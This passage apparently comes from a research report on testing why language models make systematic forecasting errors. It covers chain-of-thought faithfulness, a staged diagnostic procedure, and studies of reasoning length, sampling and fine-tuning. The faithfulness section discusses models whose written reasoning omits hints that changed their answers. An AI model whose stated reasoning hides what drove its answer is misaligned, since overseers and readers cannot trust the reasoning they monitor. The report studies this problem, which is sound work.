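| Llama 3.2 11B, Wikipedia questions | 13.1% | 0.1% | 20.9% | 65.9% |
| o4-mini, programming | 40.6% | 36.4% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

Most of Llama's correct answers came with reasoning that lacked a required fact. Feng and colleagues attribute such answers partly to coincidence, as when a model names a former leader whose spouse happens to have been born in the same place. In programming, o4-mini's reasoning often included every required fact but its code still failed, so missing facts can't explain those failures.

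Feng and colleagues call reasoning faithful if it contains the required facts, but this report uses the word differently. A model that names the former leader and reasons from that name may be describing exactly how it reached its answer, even though the required fact is missing. A missing fact also doesn't prove that the model didn't use it. With extended thinking, Qwen3 1.7B's accuracy on maths problems rose from 57.6% to 75.6%, while the share of its reasoning that contained every required fact fell from 66.8% to 19.3%. It may have reached the answers in other ways or used the facts without writing them down.

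### Does leaving something out make a text unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that any explanation must leave things out, so one that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful. Their hint test labelled at least 80% of the reasoning texts from three small models unfaithful. But when they replaced those texts with an ellipsis, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% in one. So many of the texts that omitted the hint still influenced the answer.

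A hint can also influence a model's answer through written reasoning that never mentions the hint. The professor's opinion might lead a model to write that the Hohokam built temple mounds, and that false statement might then lead to the answer. The reasoning does contribute to the answer, but a reader can't tell where the false statement came from.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many responses per question. With the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 responses from Gemma 3 4B mentioned the hint was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that the written reasoning is incomplete, since the model was able to mention the hint. But the figure would be nearly the same if each response had only a 13% chance of mentioning the hint (1 − 0.87¹⁶ is 0.89), and a reader with one response would then usually miss the influence.

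The disagreement is partly about definitions. Barez and colleagues' definition of faithfulness covers only causally important factors, so omitting a hint that reversed the answer makes a text unfaithful, but omitting a filler sentence that moved a forecast by half a point would not.

The hint results also apply less clearly to difficult questions, because many of them come from general-knowledge questions, where models often settle on an answer early. Boppana and colleagues could cut up to 80% of the reasoning on such questions without much loss of accuracy, but only 30% on difficult science questions. A forecast that requires a long calculation may depend more on the written reasoning, but the text could still omit some influences on the forecast.

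### How strong an inference each test permits

| Result | What it supports |
|---|---|
| A randomised feature changes the answer and the text omits it | Strong evidence that the text is unfaithful about that feature |
| The text mentions a feature that changed the answer | Moderate evidence of faithfulness about that feature, since the mention may be incidental |
| The numbers in the text repeatedly imply a different answer | Fairly strong evidence that something is missing from the text |
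| The answer follows an altered step | Strong evidence that the step can influence the answer, but none that the text is complete |
| The answer survives an altered step | Weak evidence that the model ignores its text |
| The text contains every required fact | Weak evidence that the model used those facts |
| Belief changes are predictable, or separately stated probabilities are incoherent | No evidence about faithfulness without a further test of the text |

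These tests are better at detecting unfaithful reasoning than at confirming that reasoning is faithful. Even if a model mentioned a hint in all 50 cases where the hint changed its answer, the true rate of omission could still be as high as about 6%. That limit applies only to the hint tested, and the model could still omit other influences that were not tested.

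## Combining the tests and trying a remedy

A tester can rule out causes of a systematic error one at a time by running several tests in a suitable order, since no single test identifies the cause of every systematic error. The tester can then try a remedy that should work for only one of the remaining causes.

### An order for the tests

1. Rule out leaked outcomes and noise. The tester uses invented cases or events from after the training cutoff, and averages repeated answers. This step comes first because a leaked outcome shrinks the errors that the later tests measure.
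2. Check what the model knows. The tester asks about each relevant fact in a separate conversation. This has to happen before any prompt contains the facts, because text in a prompt can remind a model of things it wouldn't otherwise recall.
3. Supply the evidence, such as the true report, without stating its reliability. If the tester supplied both at once, Models A and C would both move to 0.80 and would look the same.
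4. State how reliable the evidence is.
5. Ask for the prior, the likelihoods and the posterior in separate conversations, and compare the posterior with the one that Bayes' rule implies.
6. Randomise irrelevant features, such as names and list order. The prompt now contains the relevant evidence, so the model has less reason to use such a feature as a stand-in for a missing fact.

To detect a gap between what the model reports and how it behaves, the tester also needs to have it make a bet or a decision in a separate conversation.

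If stating the reliability changes nothing, the model may not fully trust the figure. This is plausible, since Noor and Yang cite an experiment in which 95% of people behaved as though they weren't fully confident in the description of their evidence. If the model does distrust the figure, making the report rarer would reveal it. By Noor and Yang's formula, Model D's trust in the stated reliability is 56% after an ordinary favourable report, but 11% after a report that should appear only 5% of the time.

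A handful of cases is enough to detect a move from 0.67 to 0.80. It takes about 125 cases to distinguish a full correction from one that stops at 0.78, as with the 0.02 shift in the matched-pair example.

### What each cause predicts

Each model in the table answers 0.67 when the correct answer is 0.80. Model F, a new one, gives this answer but bets as if the probability were 0.80. The third and fourth columns give each model's answer after a single change to its original prompt.

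| Cause | Asked separately for the relevant fact | Given the true report | Told that the report is right 80% of the time | Posterior implied by its own likelihoods | Irrelevant feature assigned at random | Probability that fits its bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing information (A) | Doesn't know it | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.67 | No effect | 0.67 |
| Recall failure (E) | Knows it | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.80 | Any effect stops when the tester supplies the fact | 0.67 |
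| Mistaken assumption (C) | Gives a wrong figure | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.67 | Any effect stops when the model learns that the feature is random | 0.67 |
| Faulty updating (B) | Knows it | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | Any effect persists | 0.67 |
| Gap between report and behaviour (F) | Knows it | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.80 | May affect the stated number but not the bets, or the reverse | 0.80 |

The relevant facts are the report's verdict for Model A and its reliability for the other models. Models A to F ignore irrelevant features, and that column therefore describes other models with the same faults.

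Among Models A, B and C, each of the main tests singles out one model and leaves the other two together.

| Test | Singles out | Pair it doesn't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the true report | A | B and C |
| State its reliability | C | A and B |
| Compare the posterior with the likelihoods | B | A and C |

Any two of these tests are enough to identify all three models. Asking about the facts directly also takes two questions, one about the verdict and one about the reliability. The answers can mislead, because a model like E gives the right figure when asked but doesn't use it in its forecast.

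Some pairs of models give the same results on all of these tests. In one pair, the first model never learned a fact, and the second stored it but can't produce it even when asked directly. Another pair is Model C and a model that never learned the report's reliability and guesses two thirds. Both say two thirds and move to 0.80 when told the true figure.

A tester could tell Model C from the guesser by showing both a short track record, such as eight correct reports out of ten. If the guess carries as much weight as three past reports, the guesser's estimate should rise from 0.67 to (2 + 8)/(3 + 10) = 0.77. If Model C's belief carries as much weight as 300 past reports, its estimate should stay at about 0.67.

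### Two faults at once

Real models can have more than one fault. Suppose a model has Model C's false belief about the report and also gives evidence half its proper weight, as Model B does. It answers 0.59. When the tester states the report's true reliability, the answer rises to 0.67, and training the model to give evidence full weight would then raise it to 0.80. In log odds, correcting the belief adds 0.35 and correcting the weight adds 0.69. If the tester corrects the weight first, the two figures swap. The fault corrected last seems twice as large, so a tester who wants to compare the faults should try both orders and average the results.

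Faults can also cancel out, so correcting a real one can make forecasts worse. A model that believes the report is right 94% of the time, but gives it half the weight it should, answers 0.80, which is correct. Correcting only the weight would move its answer to 0.94 and worsen its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.18. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2025) shows that non-Bayesian updating can outperform Bayesian updating when the learner has a wrong model of the evidence. Bohren and Hauser make a related point about a firm's search decisions, where errors in anticipating future beliefs can offset errors in interpreting evidence.

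### Supplying a fact or allowing time to think

A remedy's success is evidence about the cause of an error if the remedy works much more often for that cause than for the others. Supplying a fact should fix an error caused by missing information, but it can also fix a recall failure by acting as a cue. Sok and colleagues found that supplying just one token of the answer corrected about two thirds of the errors in which the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but under a third of those in which that token ranked below the top thousand.

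To check for this, a tester can first give a reminder that doesn't state the fact, such as "An audit has measured how often the report is right." Model E might then recall the 80% figure, whereas a model that never learned it could only guess.

Extra reasoning should mainly help with recall failures. Calderon and colleagues found that thinking recovered 40% to 65% of stored facts that models couldn't recall directly and 5% to 20% of facts they hadn't stored. Recovery is therefore between 2 and 13 times as likely for a stored fact, so recovering a fact multiplies the odds of a recall failure by that much. Not recovering it is weaker evidence, since it only reduces those odds to between 37% and 75% of what they were.

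### Longer reasoning and known biases

Longer reasoning doesn't seem to help much when the relevant information is already in the prompt. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer*, Kraishan (2026) tested seven models on 30 short management problems. Each problem had a control version and a version designed to trigger one of six known biases, such as anchoring, in which an irrelevant number pulls an estimate towards itself. Kraishan requested reasoning limits of 0 to 8,192 tokens, collected ten answers per version, and measured bias as the shift in answers between the two versions, expressed as a share of the answer scale. No model's bias reliably shrank as it reasoned more.

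However, the limits often failed to control how much the models reasoned. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 437 to 620 tokens at the three limits above zero, and GPT-5.1 used about 117 tokens at all three. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 often exceeded the lowest of these limits. For Claude and GPT-5.1, the experiment mostly compared no reasoning with a small amount, so it is weak evidence about much longer reasoning.

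Anchoring was the only bias where the models clearly erred in the same direction as people, with an average shift of 16% of the scale. The models may have treated the number in the question as a hint, or they may have had the information that it was irrelevant and used it anyway. Kraishan also asked them to restate every number in the prompt before answering. Anchoring fell on all five problems, but only by an average of 1.5% of the scale, which could be due to chance.

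The loss-aversion problems are harder to interpret. Models shifted by an average of 59% of the scale in the opposite direction to people, and Kraishan suggests that a model that maximised expected value would do the same. But such a model would ignore an irrelevant feature, so if this is right, the two versions differed in something relevant and the shift wasn't an error. These problems contribute roughly a third of the average measured bias, so better reasoning could have increased it.

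### Repeated samples of the same error

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, took 20 answers to each question and looked at the questions where the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers tended to agree, and on many questions they were all the same.

Let p be the chance that one sample is right, and κ the share of wrong samples that give the most common wrong answer. More samples make a correct majority more likely only if

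p − κ(1 − p) > 0.

With p = 0.4 and κ = 0.5, the result is 0.10, so more samples help. If κ rises to 0.8, the result is −0.08, so more samples make the wrong answer more likely to win.

Reasoning often left errors unchanged. Shen and Yao had two Qwen models answer once without reasoning and once with it. Depending on the model and benchmark, 26% to 62% of the answers that were wrong without reasoning stayed the same with it. When Qwen3-8B had to choose between an answer from partway through its reasoning and its final one, it chose the final one more than 95% of the time. When only the earlier answer was right, it chose that answer at most 7% of the time.

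A wrong answer that persists through repeated sampling and longer reasoning is a systematic error, but any of the five causes could explain it. For example, a model that lacks a fact will still lack it after 20 samples. Asking other models can show whether a different source of information helps. Shen and Yao looked at the questions in one multi-step set on which Qwen3-8B had changed its answer while reasoning. A panel of three different models got 55% of them right, compared with 25% for three new samples of Qwen3-8B. But the panel included a model with 70 billion parameters, so the panel may have done better because it had more knowledge or ability, rather than different biases.

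Shen and Yao also trained the Qwen models on their own correct answers, which should help when a model recalls a fact only occasionally. The gains were small and inconsistent. Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose from 60% to 63.5% on 200 story problems and fell from 71% to 69% on 350 general knowledge questions. These results don't suggest that unreliable recall caused most of the errors.

### Fine-tuning against overreaction

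Faulty updating should respond only to a change in how a model weighs evidence. One way to make that change is to train the model on coherence, as Atwell and colleagues did. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) describes another way, which is to train the model on correct forecasts. In that study, Qwen3-32B received the last 40 values of a series with persistence ρ, like those in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, and forecast the next two. The slope of forecast errors on forecast revisions was negative at all six values of ρ, ranging from −0.46 at ρ = 0 to −0.26 at ρ = 1, which the researchers interpret as overreaction.

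Telling the model that it was a sophisticated rational investor hardly changed the slopes, and warning it about extrapolation still left them between −0.44 and −0.15. The researchers then trained the model on about 30,000 examples with the best possible forecast as the target. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small number of additional ones. On new series, the trained model's slopes were between −0.07 and 0, and none differed significantly from zero.

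This result fits faulty updating, but the prompt supplied past values without ρ, so the model may instead have mistakenly assumed that the series were more persistent than they were. The training series had the same six values of ρ as the test series, so the model could have learned what kind of series to expect instead of a better way to weigh evidence. Testing the model on series with other values of ρ, or with an average far from zero, would help separate these explanations.

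Erratic forecasts could also have produced the original slopes. When ρ is 0, the best forecast is always 0, but the original model's forecasts had a standard deviation of 18.9 for one step ahead and 21.2 for two. If this variation were pure noise, the slope would be

−18.9² / (18.9² + 21.2²) = −0.44,

which is close to the measured −0.46. The researchers set the model to choose the most probable token at each step. This makes an answer repeatable, but the answer may still depend on irrelevant details of the series. Regressing the forecasts on the latest value would show whether the model was overreacting to it.

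Some error also remained after training: when ρ was 0, the model's two-step forecasts still averaged 6 instead of 0. The regression could miss this because it uses the errors of the one-step forecasts, which were now nearly correct.

*Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* doesn't test whether the correction transfers to other tasks. For stock returns, the researchers trained the model separately on actual returns from 2001 to 2011 and tested it on 2016 to 2024. Before training, an extra percentage point in a stock's latest monthly return raised the model's forecast for the next month by 0.39 points. After training, it lowered the forecast by 0.12 points. The actual return for the next month was only about 0.05 points lower, so the trained model overestimated the reversal. Its average forecast also rose from 1.1% to 2.9% a month, although actual returns averaged 1.1%. But it became better at predicting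 which stocks would do well in a given month.

The stock-return training taught the model a fact about markets, that returns tend to reverse. If the original model didn't know this, the training filled a gap in its knowledge, and the improvement is no evidence that the model had been weighing its evidence wrongly.

### Finding out what the training changed

Researchers can look inside a trained model to see whether training changed its beliefs or how it uses them. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studies two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights to a user whose preferences they aren't given. In each of five rounds, the model recommends one of three flights and is then shown which one the user prefers. One version was trained on the recommendations of a program that applies Bayes' rule,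 and the other on the users' actual choices. The first matched the program's recommendations 84% of the time, and the second 69%.

Tsvilodub and colleagues used probes to estimate each version's beliefs about the user, then calculated the best recommendation from those beliefs. These calculated recommendations matched the program's 86% of the time for the Bayes-trained version and 78% for the other. Calculating the recommendations this way for both versions reduced the gap between them from 15 percentage points to 8. This suggests that about half of the Bayes-trained version's advantage came from better beliefs and half from better use of them. The split is approximate because a probe can extract information that the model doesn't use.

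Tsvilodub and colleagues tested whether the beliefs affected the recommendations by inserting a new belief about the user into each version's internal state. The Bayes-trained version made the right recommendation 77% of the time, with equal weight given to cases where the recommendation should change and cases where it should stay the same. The version trained on users' choices scored 52%, close to chance. Its score rose to 61% when the researchers instead inserted the Bayes-trained version's representation of the belief. The better representation therefore helped, but this version still didn't use it as well as the Bayes-trained version did.
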